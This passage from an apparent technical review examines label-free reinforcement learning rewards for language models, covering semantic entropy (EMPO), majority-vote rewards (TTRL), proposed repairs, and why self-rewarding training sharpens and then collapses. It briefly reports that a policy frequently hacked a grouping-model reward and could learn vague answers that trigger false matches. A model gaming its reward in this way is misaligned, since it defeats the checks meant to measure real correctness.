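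In mathematics, EMPO matched GRPO, but its higher average at 7B is weak evidence that it did better. The whole advantage came from AMC23, a set of 40 competition questions, where EMPO scored 65.0% and GRPO 57.5%. Each model gave one greedy answer per question, so they differed by only three correct answers. On the other four tests, GRPO averaged 44.2% and EMPO 43.9%.

Labels helped more on general questions. GRPO scored higher than EMPO on MMLU-Pro at every model size, by 4.4 points at 7B. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, EMPO scored 3.5 points higher than GRPO at 3B, 5.0 lower at 7B and almost the same at 14B. EMPO also raised the mathematics average of an instruction-tuned 3B Llama model from 20.8 to 26.3, while GRPO raised it to 27.0.

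A separate group, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), found a larger gap on open-ended questions. In *Why Semantic Entropy Fails*, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to answer questions about stories (NarrativeQA) and research papers (Qasper). They counted an answer as correct if its words overlapped enough with the reference answer. EMPO answered 57.4% of the story questions correctly, and GRPO with labels answered 66.2%. Both answered only about 12% of the research paper questions correctly. Reference answers here vary in wording and detail, so grouping answers by meaning is harder than in mathematics.

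### Who decides that two answers match?

EMPO uses no reference answers in its reward, but it needs a program or model to recognise equivalent answers. For mathematics, Zhang and colleagues used regular expressions (fixed text-matching rules) and a parser for mathematical expressions. These rules have the same weaknesses as those in answer-key verifiers, but here a missed match splits a group of equivalent answers. If two of the four rollouts that answer 15 ended in "fifteen" and the rules missed the match, the groups would have sizes 3, 2, 2 and 1, and the correct group would be the largest. That would be luck, since missed matches can just as easily split the correct group.

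Grouping free-form answers by meaning requires a model. An early version of EMPO used DeBERTa, as Kuhn and colleagues had. According to the paper's appendix, DeBERTa grouped the answers poorly, training was hard to scale up, and the policy frequently hacked the reward. Kuhn and colleagues had measured an accuracy of over 90% on short factual answers, whereas EMPO's answers included matrices, code and several lines of text. Their test also didn't include a policy that could exploit the grouping model's mistakes.

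False matches are the more dangerous error in training because a policy can learn to cause them. If a vague answer seems to match almost anything, a rollout that gives it can end up in the wrong group. Once most rollouts give that answer, each of those rollouts earns a reward close to 1.

The published version of EMPO uses General-Verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter answer checker that Huang and colleagues also tested. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) built it in stages for *General-Reasoner*.

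1. They collected questions from educational websites and kept those with a clearly identifiable answer written by a person.
2. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro picked out about a million questions with short answers that could be checked.
3. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote eight solutions to each question. Ma and colleagues discarded questions on which all eight were right or all eight were wrong, leaving about 230,000.
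4. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on Gemini's answers and on its judgements of whether answers matched the references.

EMPO's grouping therefore draws on human-written answers and the judgement of a larger commercial model. Some of these judgements require subject knowledge. In one example from Ma and colleagues, the checker must know that 4.9 joules and 4.9 newton-metres are the same amount of work.

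General-Verifier agreed with Gemini on 78.7% of a sample of 50,000 answers that Gemini considered correct, while a rule-based checker agreed on 22.2%. General-Verifier would still split off about one in five answers that Gemini would match. Because the sample contains only pairs that Gemini accepted, the result doesn't show how often General-Verifier accepts a false match.

EMPO uses the checker differently from how it was trained. The prompt contains the question and two of the policy's own answers, one of which is labelled as the ground truth although nobody has checked it. The code immediately compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", whereas Ma and colleagues trained the checker to write out its reasoning first. EMPO also takes a shortcut by comparing each new answer with only one member of each group. A checker that tolerates rounding might match 2.0 with 2.1 and 2.1 with 2.2, but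 not 2.0 with 2.2. The groups would then depend on the order of the rollouts.

As Zhang and colleagues argue, a checker that only matches answers is still weaker supervision than an answer key or a reward model. It also takes little time to run, adding 18% to the training time of the 7B model on general questions. But EMPO is "fully unsupervised", as they claim, only in the sense that it uses no task labels. A larger model also influenced which questions were used, because the researchers removed those on which Llama 3.3 70B had written more than 4,096 tokens, treating length as a sign of difficulty.

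Some newer methods don't use a model to judge pairs of answers. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) turns each question and answer into a vector and groups nearby vectors, although its encoder, supervised SimCSE, was also trained on labelled sentence pairs. Grouping by closeness is risky for mathematics, because "x = 12" and "x = 15" are similar sentences with incompatible meanings.

*Silence the Judge* (2026) uses the policy's internal activations at the last token of each solution. On school mathematics problems, 913 correct solutions lay at an average distance of 0.25 from the centre of the cluster, and 34 incorrect ones at 1.03. But over 96% of these solutions were correct, so the correct ones largely determined where the centre was. A wrong answer given 96% of the time could produce the same gap. The test shows that the activations can separate common solutions from unusual ones, which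 a grouping method needs, but not that they indicate whether a solution is correct.

### Weighting and ordering questions

Other researchers keep the answer key as the reward and use semantic entropy to decide how much, or when, to train on each question. A consistently wrong answer does far less damage in this setup because, although its low entropy makes the question look easy, every rollout earns the same reward of 0, so GRPO makes no update.

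*SEED-GRPO* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shrinks the advantages on questions with high semantic entropy, on the grounds that large updates are risky when the model is unsure. With eight rollouts per question, its best run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 56.6 on five mathematics tests, compared with 51.4 for Dr.GRPO, the same kind of training without the weighting. With 16 rollouts, the weighted version reached 58.2. The eight-rollout comparison is weaker than it looks because the weighted version averaged 54.7 over three runs, and the run that scored 56.6 lasted 928 steps while the baseline lasted 400. After 384 steps, the weighted version was behind on AIME 2024 (40.0 against 43.3) and ahead on MATH (81.4 against 80.0). The weighting may also be slight, since the formula multiplies relative entropy by 0.02 before applying a linear function. If that function is 1 − x, no advantage shrinks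 by more than 2%.

Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, use semantic entropy to order the training questions. They sample eight answers to each question before training, then train first on the lower-entropy half of the data and then on the rest. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this ordering raised GRPO's average over six mathematics tests from 35.4 to 42.1. The untrained model averaged 37.9, so part of the gain came from avoiding the harm that ordinary GRPO did in this setting. With separate constraints on individual tokens already in place, the ordering raised the average only from 43.3 to 43.8, and using three stages instead of two lowered it to 42.3.

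*Why Semantic Entropy Fails* questions whether high-entropy questions deserve less weight. Disagreement among rollouts often gives GRPO something to learn from, because some rollouts are right and others wrong. Entropy also doesn't measure how far apart the answers are, so a near miss counts as much as a completely mistaken approach. The paper's proposed replacement measures distances between answers and gives more weight to questions on which the rewards vary. On NarrativeQA, weighting by semantic entropy raised GRPO's accuracy from 66.2% to 71.8%, and the best version of the replacement raised it to 73.8%. Semantic entropy was therefore useful alongside labels, even though it is a crude measure of uncertainty. EMPO, which had no labels, reached 57.4% in the same experiments.

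## How does a majority vote replace the answer key, and when is it wrong?

A majority-vote reward uses the most frequent final answer in a group of rollouts as a pseudo-label, a stand-in for the reference answer.

### From answering to training

Researchers used voting to answer questions before they used it to train models. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), Xuezhi Wang and colleagues sampled several lines of reasoning for each question and returned the most frequent final answer. Later that year, in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Jiaxin Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the lines of its own reasoning that led to the majority answer.

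Zuo and colleagues combined voting with reinforcement learning in April 2025. For each question, their method, TTRL (Test-Time Reinforcement Learning), works as follows.

1. The policy samples 64 rollouts, and a program extracts the final answer from each.
2. The most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label.
3. TTRL keeps 32 of the 64 rollouts for training, and gives each a reward of 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
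4. GRPO updates the policy. When the same question comes up again, the updated policy holds a new vote.

Sampling more rollouts than the update needs makes the vote steadier without making the update use more compute. Unlike the 2022 training method, TTRL changes its labels as the policy changes, and it makes losing answers less likely as well as imitating winning ones.

"Test-time" means that the training questions come from the test itself. Zuo and colleagues trained on each test's questions separately, without the answers, and then measured accuracy on those same questions. For AIME 2024, they trained on 30 questions for 80 rounds. The table shows pass@1 before and after training.

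| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

All four models improved a great deal in mathematics, but on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, the gains were at most 4.9 points, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost 1.4. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the five difficulty levels in MATH-500, it gained 45 points on the easiest questions and 17 on the hardest. Its outputs also became much shorter, so better reasoning may not be the only cause of the gains.

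Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved almost as much on MATH-500 with voted labels for the test questions as with the true answers. The gap is wider when the training questions are separate from the test. In *Dual Consensus*, Du, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 14,000 competition questions and averaged their scores over eight other tests. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 44.9 before training, 50.2 after training on votes and 53.5 after training on true answers, so voting produced about 60% of the gain from true answers. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the scores were 27.3, 27.8 and 31.5, so voting produced only about an eighth of the gain.

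### How training can beat the original vote

If the labels never changed and training on one question had no effect on the others, training could at most make the policy always give the original model's majority answer. Its accuracy would then equal the original model's majority-vote accuracy, maj@64.

A model trained with TTRL can become more accurate than the original model's majority vote. On AMC, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points above the original model's vote accuracy, both measured on 16 samples. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also beat its original vote on every test, with 64 samples per question.

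This is possible because neither assumption holds. The policy uses the same parameters for every question, so training on questions where the vote is right can change its answers to the rest. Suppose it answers a hard question correctly 12% of the time but gives one wrong answer 15% of the time. A large vote will usually pick that wrong answer. If training on other questions raises the share of correct answers to 18%, the next vote will usually be right, and the reward will start to reinforce the correct answer. Zuo and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because vote accuracy and average accuracy rose together during the AMC run.

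Labels can also get worse. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracked which MATH-500 questions a model could solve as training went on. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct ended up solving about 90% of the questions that its original vote had got right, so training can lose correct answers. It also solved some questions that the vote had got wrong, so the original vote does not set an upper limit on what the model can solve.

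### How a wrong label can give the right reward

When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, only 37% of its majority-vote labels were correct, but 92% of its rewards were. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to "lucky hits", in which a wrong answer correctly earns 0 because it differs from the label, even though the label is also wrong.

When the label is wrong, two groups of rollouts get the wrong reward: those that match the label, and those that give the correct answer. The share of correct rewards is therefore

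1 − (share of the winning wrong answer) − (share of the correct answer)

In the running example, most of the rollouts are in one of these groups. A more scattered sample with the same wrong label does much better:

| Sample of eight | Ending in 15 | Ending in 12 (correct) | Other answers | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 of 8 |
| Scattered | 2 | 1 | 5, all different | 5 of 8 |

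The base model's answers on AIME were scattered. The most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of its predictions, so most wrong answers didn't match the majority-vote label and correctly received a reward of 0.

As with self-verification on Countdown, the vote's high reward accuracy can mean little. The original model averaged 12.9% on AIME, so a scorer that gave every answer 0 would have had a reward accuracy of roughly 87%, only five points below the vote. Zuo and colleagues nevertheless argue that the vote's accuracy gives training a reliable basis, and even suggest that a weaker model can produce more accurate rewards because it makes more mistakes.

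In the scattered sample, the two rollouts ending in 15 each get an advantage of +1.73, and the other six, including the correct one, get −0.58, so the update still favours the wrong answer. Rad and colleagues' J, the average reward of correct rollouts minus that of wrong ones, is always negative when the label is wrong, because no correct rollout earns the reward.

A mistaken label can do even more damage when the answers are scattered. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *What If Consensus Lies?* that if a fraction f of the rollouts match the label, GRPO gives each of them an advantage of √((1 − f)/f). As fewer rollouts match, the update reinforces each matching one more strongly, with an advantage of 1.00 when half of them match and 2.24 when 16.6% do.

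The improvement more likely came from the correct labels than from the lucky rewards. Every reward was right on 37% of the questions, and the policy had plenty to learn from them because it rarely gave the correct answer on any single attempt. Scattered wrong answers probably help most by letting a correct answer win the vote even when the policy rarely gives it. A correct answer with 20% of the probability will win almost any large vote if no wrong answer has more than 5%.

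### Why more votes can make the label worse

Wang and colleagues distinguish two causes of a wrong label. The policy's most probable answer may be wrong, which they call population-majority bias. Or the most common answer in the sample may differ by chance from the policy's most probable answer, which they call finite-rollout variation.

Their analysis assumes that a question has only two possible answers. Let B be 1 if the more probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let V be the chance that a vote picks the less probable one. The chance of a wrong label is then

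U = (1 − B)V + B(1 − V)

Let U be the probability that the label is wrong, and V the probability that the majority vote picks the less probable answer. If the more probable answer is correct, the label is wrong only when the vote picks the other one, so U = V. If the more probable answer is incorrect, the label is wrong whenever the vote picks it, so U = 1 − V.

With m rollouts, each correct with probability ρ, V is at most exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²). It shrinks quickly as m grows, which helps in the first case and hurts in the second. Consider five votes from a policy that is right 60% of the time. The chance that at least three are correct is

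10(0.6³)(0.4²) + 5(0.6⁴)(0.4) + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 68%

If the policy is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives a 32% chance of a correct label. The table shows this chance for larger votes.

| Rollouts in the vote | Each correct 60% of the time | Each correct 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 65 | 95% | 5% |

In the second column of results, small votes are sometimes right by chance, and larger votes eliminate these chance successes. More samples make the label more stable whether or not it is correct. Wang and colleagues tested 16, 32 and 64 rollouts per question on AMC and found that larger votes gave steadier labels and steadier improvement.

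For a large vote to pick the correct answer reliably, that answer only needs to be more probable than any single wrong one. Most mathematics questions have many possible answers, so its probability can be below 50%. If the running example reflects the policy's real probabilities, the policy answers 15 50% of the time and 12 37.5% of the time. A vote over eight samples will sometimes pick 12, but a vote over several hundred almost never will.

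Sampling can reduce V, but it can't detect B, just as semantic entropy can't detect a consistent error. Detecting either requires information from outside the policy.

### Agreement without accuracy

Wang and colleagues report a training run with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025 in which almost all of the voted labels were wrong from the beginning. As training continued, the share of rollouts that gave the winning answer rose towards 100%, while accuracy fell to zero.

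This run shows the mechanism clearly, but the model had little accuracy to lose, since it started at only 0.8%, or about eight correct answers in 960 attempts. Wang and colleagues' results on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro are more worrying, because the same model fell from 39.5% to 10.9% with TTRL. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct started at 43.5% and collapsed before the end, while the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 72.4% to 76.1%. The final figures come from the last checkpoint of each run, so they include late declines that a best-checkpoint score would hide.

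Average accuracy can also hide losses on individual questions. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) compares accuracy on each question at the start and end of training. It counts a question as learned if the model failed it at the start but solved it by the end, and as degraded if the model could solve it at the start but became less accurate. The table gives the results for MATH-500.

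| Model | Learned | Degraded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.2% | 53.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.6% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.4% | 0.8% |

Qwen3-4B was mostly safe because its majority vote was already reliably right on 74.4% of the questions. The low figures for learned questions suggest that TTRL mostly makes a model more consistent on questions it can already solve.

Lin and colleagues report that Llama's overall score rose from 43.9 to 52.1, which is hard to reconcile with their other Llama figures. Accuracy on the degraded questions fell by 63 points on average. That alone should have lowered the overall score by more than 30 points, and no other group of questions gained nearly enough to offset this. The overall score may come from an earlier checkpoint than the question counts. It is plausible that weaker models lose more, and this agrees with Wang and colleagues' results,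 but the exact size of the Llama loss is doubtful.

### Repairs that use the model's own samples

Many proposed fixes try to get a better label or a gentler update from the same rollouts. The fixes in this part use no outside information, so each depends on some other feature of the rollouts being related to correctness.

**Smaller updates after close votes.** Wang and colleagues' method, PC-Dr.DPO, addresses only sampling variation. It trains on pairs of winning and losing rollouts and makes smaller updates when the winning answer has a small share of the votes, since another sample might have produced a different winner. This caution does not help when a wrong answer wins easily. The method also stores solutions to questions on which the policy once agreed unanimously, and retrains on them if the vote later changes. Wang and colleagues report that it matched or beat the best competing method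 in 24 of 30 settings, but two of the 24 are ties in which every method collapsed, both on AIME 2025 with models that started below 1%.

**Abstention and negative labels.** SCRL, a method from Yan and colleagues, accepts the winning answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. In the running example, the answer 15 leads 12 by exactly 12.5 points, so SCRL would not label either as correct. It also labels an answer as wrong if it has less than 12.5% of the votes and its rollouts have at least average token entropy. This rule can't apply to a sample of eight rollouts, where a single vote is already 12.5%, but SCRL normally uses 32 or 64.

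Abstention alone was not enough. With Qwen2.5-3B on AIME 2025, the full method raised accuracy from 1.9% to 8.4%. Accuracy reached only 1.2% without negative labels and 3.9% without the strict rule for positive labels. Yan and colleagues found that the negative labels were almost always right. This is partly because a weak model's rare answers are nearly always wrong, which makes negative labels easier to get right than positive ones.

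SCRL still updates the policy when no answer gets a positive or negative label, because its reward includes a small term that favours answers with low token entropy. Only this term remains in that case, and GRPO magnifies it by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. In the running example, the update would favour whichever answer the policy had written most confidently, with all the weaknesses of a confidence reward.

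**Soft weights.** Some methods, such as EMPO, spread the reward over several answers instead of choosing a single winner. According to Yan and colleagues, RESTRAIN (Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this with weighted pseudo-labels and penalises rollouts with low confidence. Du, Huang and Li (2026) propose a similar method, DARE, in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. It divides each answer's vote count by the average token entropy of its rollouts, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

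Suppose that in the running example the rollouts ending in 12 have an average entropy of 0.2 and the others 0.4. The scores before rescaling are 4/0.4 = 10 for 15, 3/0.2 = 15 for 12 and 1/0.4 = 2.5 for 9. The correct answer, 12, gets the largest reward, 0.55, compared with 0.36 for 15. If the entropies were reversed, the weighting would strengthen the wrong answer instead. Soft weights therefore favor a correct minority answer only when the policy is more confident in it than in the majority answer.

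Training on majority votes can also narrow the range of answers a model gives. Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with TTRL on AIME 2025 and tested it on AMC. Its accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 23.2% to 27.3%, but its chance of finding a correct answer in 16 attempts (pass@16) fell from 67.5% to 54.2%. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou et al., 2025) introduced EVOL-RL, which counters this by combining the majority vote with a reward for novelty.

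DARE has a bonus with a related purpose. If an answer has vote share s and average entropy u, the bonus is α(1 − s)(1 − u), where α sets its strength. Rare answers get more, provided that the policy wrote them confidently. However, the bonus has less effect under GRPO than it appears to. If every answer has the same entropy, the total reward is

s + α(1 − s)(1 − u) = s(1 − α(1 − u)) + α(1 − u)

This is the vote share multiplied by one constant and added to another, and GRPO's normalisation removes both constants. The advantages are the same as without the bonus, so an answer gains nothing just from being rare. DARE's bonus affects the advantages only through differences in entropy, so it is another confidence reward.

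**Two-stage votes.** The method in *Dual Consensus*, called DCRL, tests whether an answer survives a disturbance to the model. The policy first produces a group of rollouts. A temporary copy then takes one training step that makes those outputs less likely, and produces a second group. If an answer has share p₀ in the first group and p₁ in the second, its score is the harmonic mean

2p₀p₁/(p₀ + p₁)

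which is high only if both shares are high. Suppose the share of 15 falls from 4/8 to 1/8, while that of 12 stays at 3/8. Their scores are 0.20 and 0.375, so 12 becomes the label. Rollouts ending in 12 earn 1, and those ending in 15 earn 0.5 for having won the first vote. After GRPO's normalisation within the first group, 12 gets an advantage of +1.13 and 15 gets −0.38.

This works if the wrong answer is less robust than the right one. Du, Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it fails when both groups share the same bias. In the experiments with separate training questions, DCRL averaged 3.6 points higher than TTRL with the Llama model, 1.0 higher with Qwen3-4B-Base and 0.7 higher with Qwen3-8B-Base. For the 8B model, replacing the second vote with an ordinary one lowered the average over five tests only from 56.3 to 56.0. Always training on both groups, instead of adding the second only once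 the first had largely agreed, lowered it to 53.4.

Lin and colleagues' method, TTRL-Guard, monitors for the loss of correct answers by calculating each question's flip rate, the share of recent training steps in which the winning answer changed. In the Llama run on MATH-500, correct answers made up 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and only 3.3% after it had collapsed. They call the early period the extinction window because a correct answer can still recover then but rarely does later.

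TTRL-Guard uses three measures against this. It reduces the reward while the winning answer keeps changing. It gives a small reward to losing answers with at least a quarter of the votes, which would include 12 in the running example. It also skips some of the updates for a contested question once the votes have settled on one answer. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each measure improved on TTRL's average of 42.3 over four tests, and all three together reached 45.5.

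Like the vote, the flip rate doesn't show whether the winning answer is correct, because it falls either way. Skipping updates on settled questions therefore slows the learning of correct answers as well as wrong ones. Lin and colleagues say the method works best when initial accuracy is between about 30% and 70%, and that its settings need tuning for each dataset. Tuning them by accuracy requires labelled questions.

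### Checking votes with a tool

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) adds information that the policy's samples don't contain. Its method, T3RL, has a language model translate the calculations in each rollout into a short Python program. An interpreter runs the program, and the rollout passes if the program's result matches the rollout's final answer. A rollout that passes counts as several votes (five in the best-performing setting), and a rollout that fails counts as one vote.

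In the running example, suppose two of the three rollouts ending in 12 pass the check, and so does one of the four ending in 15. The answer 12 gets 5 + 5 + 1 = 11 votes and 15 gets 5 + 3 = 8, so the correct answer wins despite one false pass and one false rejection.

The check needs this tolerance because its verdicts can be wrong. Python does the arithmetic reliably, but the model can mistranslate the reasoning into code, or faithfully translate reasoning that was already wrong. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the programs, about three-quarters of the verdicts on rollouts from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B were right, and fewer than half of the rollouts that passed were correct. Giving extra weight to rollouts that passed worked better than discarding every rollout that failed.

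Liao and colleagues also measured how much of the gain came from the tool and how much from the extra model. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 15.8 with plain voting, 18.3 when the second model judged the rollouts without running code, and 20.8 when it ran code. When the policy wrote its own checking programs, it scored only 16.7. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the policy's own programs produced nearly all of the gain. So the extra model is not always necessary, but the policy must be able to write usable code.

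The next table compares the repairs with plain voting on AIME, using one result for each.

| Repair | Outside information | Model and year of test | Vote alone | With repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCRL | none | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 2025 | 19.0 | 22.8 |
| RESTRAIN | none | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 2024 | 10.0 | 16.7 |
| DARE | none | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 2024 | 15.8 | 19.8 |
| DCRL | none | Qwen3-8B-Base, 2024 | 19.8 | 22.8 |
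| TTRL-Guard | none | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 2025 | 15.6 | 24.1 |
| T3RL | results of running code | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 2024 | 15.8 | 20.8 |

Each test has only 30 questions, so these gains amount to roughly one to three questions. The scores are also noisy. SCRL's score with Qwen2.5-Math-7B was 26.9 with 32 rollouts per vote but 22.8 with 64, although a larger vote should give a steadier label. The models and settings differ, so we can't rank the methods from this table. It does show that repairs that use no outside information can improve on plain voting in competition mathematics, where wrong answers are scattered.

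Outside information made a much larger difference in a test on logic puzzles. Each puzzle has two characters, each either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Plain voting lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while T3RL raised it to 78.5%. Here the checking model translated the puzzle into logical constraints, and the Z3 solver tested the policy's solution against them. As with Countdown, the question contains everything needed to check an answer, so T3RL comes close to using a rule verifier and needs the vote much less.

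### Why voting needs short, comparable answers

Voting works only if a program can tell when different rollouts give the same answer. This is easy with numbers, but 32 essays on the same subject will almost certainly be 32 different texts. Each would get one vote, and the result would depend on how the program breaks ties. The code in Zuo and colleagues' paper picks the first of the tied answers, so the first essay would get an advantage of +5.57 and the others −0.18, whatever their quality. Programs and proofs have the same problem, since two correct ones rarely match word for word.

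Even numerical answers can be hard to compare. Minerva, a set of scientific and mathematical problems, has many answers that depend on rounding or can be written in several equivalent forms. Yan and colleagues suspect that these variations divided Qwen2.5-3B's correct answers into small groups, so SCRL's strict rule often selected no answer. SCRL scored 29.5 on Minerva, compared with 31.6 for TTRL. EMPO extends voting to longer answers by grouping them by meaning, but the groups are only as reliable as the helper model that matches the answers.

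Wrong answers also agree far more often on a multiple-choice question than on an open one. With four options, formatting differences never split the vote, but every wrong answer falls on one of only three options. This may partly explain why TTRL gained so little on GPQA, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B started only four points above guessing, and why plain voting failed on the logic puzzles, which have four possible solutions each. AIME suits voting much better because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Two rollouts that make different mistakes will usually end in different numbers, so a correct answer can win with a small share of the votes.

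## Why do self-generated rewards help at first and then do harm?

Majority votes, semantic groups and confidence scores mostly reward what the policy already tends to write. Training on them therefore raises accuracy if that tendency is usually right, but entrenches mistakes if it is usually wrong. He et al. call this process sharpening. They derive it for majority voting from the KL-penalised objective in the first section, then measure how long it helps.

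### How the leading answer takes over

Under that objective, the best policy multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. A vote gives r = 1 to every output that ends in the majority answer and r = 0 to the rest. If the majority answer starts with a share p of the probability, its new share is

p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the share divided by everything else:

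p′/(1 − p′) = e^(1/β) · p/(1 − p)

A full update, which reaches the best policy, therefore multiplies the odds by e^(1/β), or about 2.72 at β = 1. He et al. then use the updated policy as the reference for the next round, so the odds grow by the same factor again. Suppose the wrong answer, 15, starts with 40% of the probability and the correct answer, 12, with 30%.

| Full updates | Odds of 15 | Share of 15 | Share of 12 |
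|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 4.93 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 13.4 | 0.93 | 0.03 |

If 12 had started with the 40%, it would have risen through the same values, because the formula makes no reference to the truth.

The growth repeats only if the reference model moves during training. In the usual objective, the penalty always compares the policy with the original model. The best policy then multiplies the original odds only once, and the share of 15 would stop at 0.64 however long training lasted. In practice this offers little protection, because β is usually tiny. At β = 0.005, which He and colleagues tested, the factor is e^200, and a single full update takes the share almost to 1. Their default runs had no penalty, so the derivation describes the direction of training better than its speed.

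### What the theorem assumes

He et al. prove that the majority answer's share tends to 1, with the remainder shrinking by a factor of e^(−1/β) per update. In the main text, they assume that the majority answer never changes and that its share rises at every update.

A share that keeps rising does not have to reach 1. It could go from 0.40 to 0.45, 0.475, 0.4875 and so on, and never pass 0.50. The proof in the appendix rules this out with a stronger condition, that every update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to a full update. In the example, the steps shrink towards zero while most of that distance remains. If each update covers a tenth of the distance and β is 1, the gap between the share and 1 eventually shrinks by about 6% per update. The main text's rate of 63% applies only to full updates. One inequality in the proof is reversed, but the conclusion still holds, because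 the gap keeps shrinking steadily as long as the share never falls below its starting value.

The assumption of an unchanging majority is harder to defend. He et al. argue that a large vote picks the most probable answer, and that this answer stays the most probable because its share keeps rising. They tested this by training separately on each of four mathematics questions, with 1,024 rollouts per vote. Each question's leading answer started with 7% to 15% of the rollouts, never lost the lead, and had at least 98.5% after 50 steps.

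Ordinary training takes each majority vote over far fewer rollouts than this check does, typically eight in these experiments. If the policy answers 15 (50% of the time), 12 (37.5%) or 9 (12.5%), then 12 wins about a quarter of such votes outright. Unlike the check, ordinary training also covers thousands of questions with one set of parameters, so an update on one question can change the most common answer to another.

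In practice, majority answers change during training, sometimes for the better. The Qwen2.5-Math models that Zuo and colleagues trained became more accurate than their own majority votes before training, which would have been impossible if the majority answers had stayed fixed.

Sharpening alone does not explain a general collapse. If every majority answer stayed fixed, accuracy would end at that of the original majority vote, which is usually higher than that of a single attempt. Accuracy would fall on questions where the majority was wrong, but the average would normally rise. For accuracy to fall towards zero, the policy has to abandon correct majority answers, which violates the theorem's assumption that majority answers stay fixed.

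He and colleagues also extend the argument to other intrinsic rewards, with what they call a proof sketch. The sketch assumes that a more probable output always earns a higher reward. Sequence probability meets this condition, but mean log-probability does not when outputs differ in length. For example, ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.35, while a hundred tokens at 0.95 each have a joint probability of 0.006 but a higher mean log-probability. He and colleagues acknowledge that the sketch does not cover self-certainty. Their claim that all intrinsic rewards sharpen the policy therefore rests more on experiments than on proof.

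### Rise and fall in longer runs

The main experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the roughly 17,000 *DAPO* questions, 64 per step. At first, training on votes matched or beat training on true answers on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. The two runs then diverged, as the vote reward kept rising while reward accuracy and the test scores fell.

He and colleagues varied the temperature, the size of each update's batch, the KL penalty and the number of rollouts. When they split each batch of rollouts into updates on one question at a time, training collapsed within 20 steps, because most updates used rollouts from an older version of the policy. A KL penalty of 0.005 delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. When they combined the most stable settings and trained for longer, training collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

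Training also collapsed sooner when more rollouts voted on each question. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 rollouts per question and within 220 with 16, while runs with eight or fewer lasted the whole first pass. He et al. suggest that a larger vote strengthens the majority signal. However, their formula does not include the number of rollouts. Another possible explanation is that small votes pick a different winner more often, which may interrupt the takeover.

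Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had described the same pattern almost a year earlier in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes from 32 rollouts, with 16 questions per step, and tested it on three competition sets. When the model trained on MATH questions, or on AIME questions from before 2024, its peak scores roughly equalled those from training on true answers. When it trained on *DAPO*, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the final level reached with true answers, and then fell. Training for more than two passes on MATH also ended in collapse.

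Step counts from the two groups are not directly comparable. Shafayat and colleagues saw their peak after 6,400 to 9,600 questions, about halfway through the first pass, while the most stable run by He and colleagues covered about 64,000. The difference in rollouts could explain much of this gap, although the models also differed.

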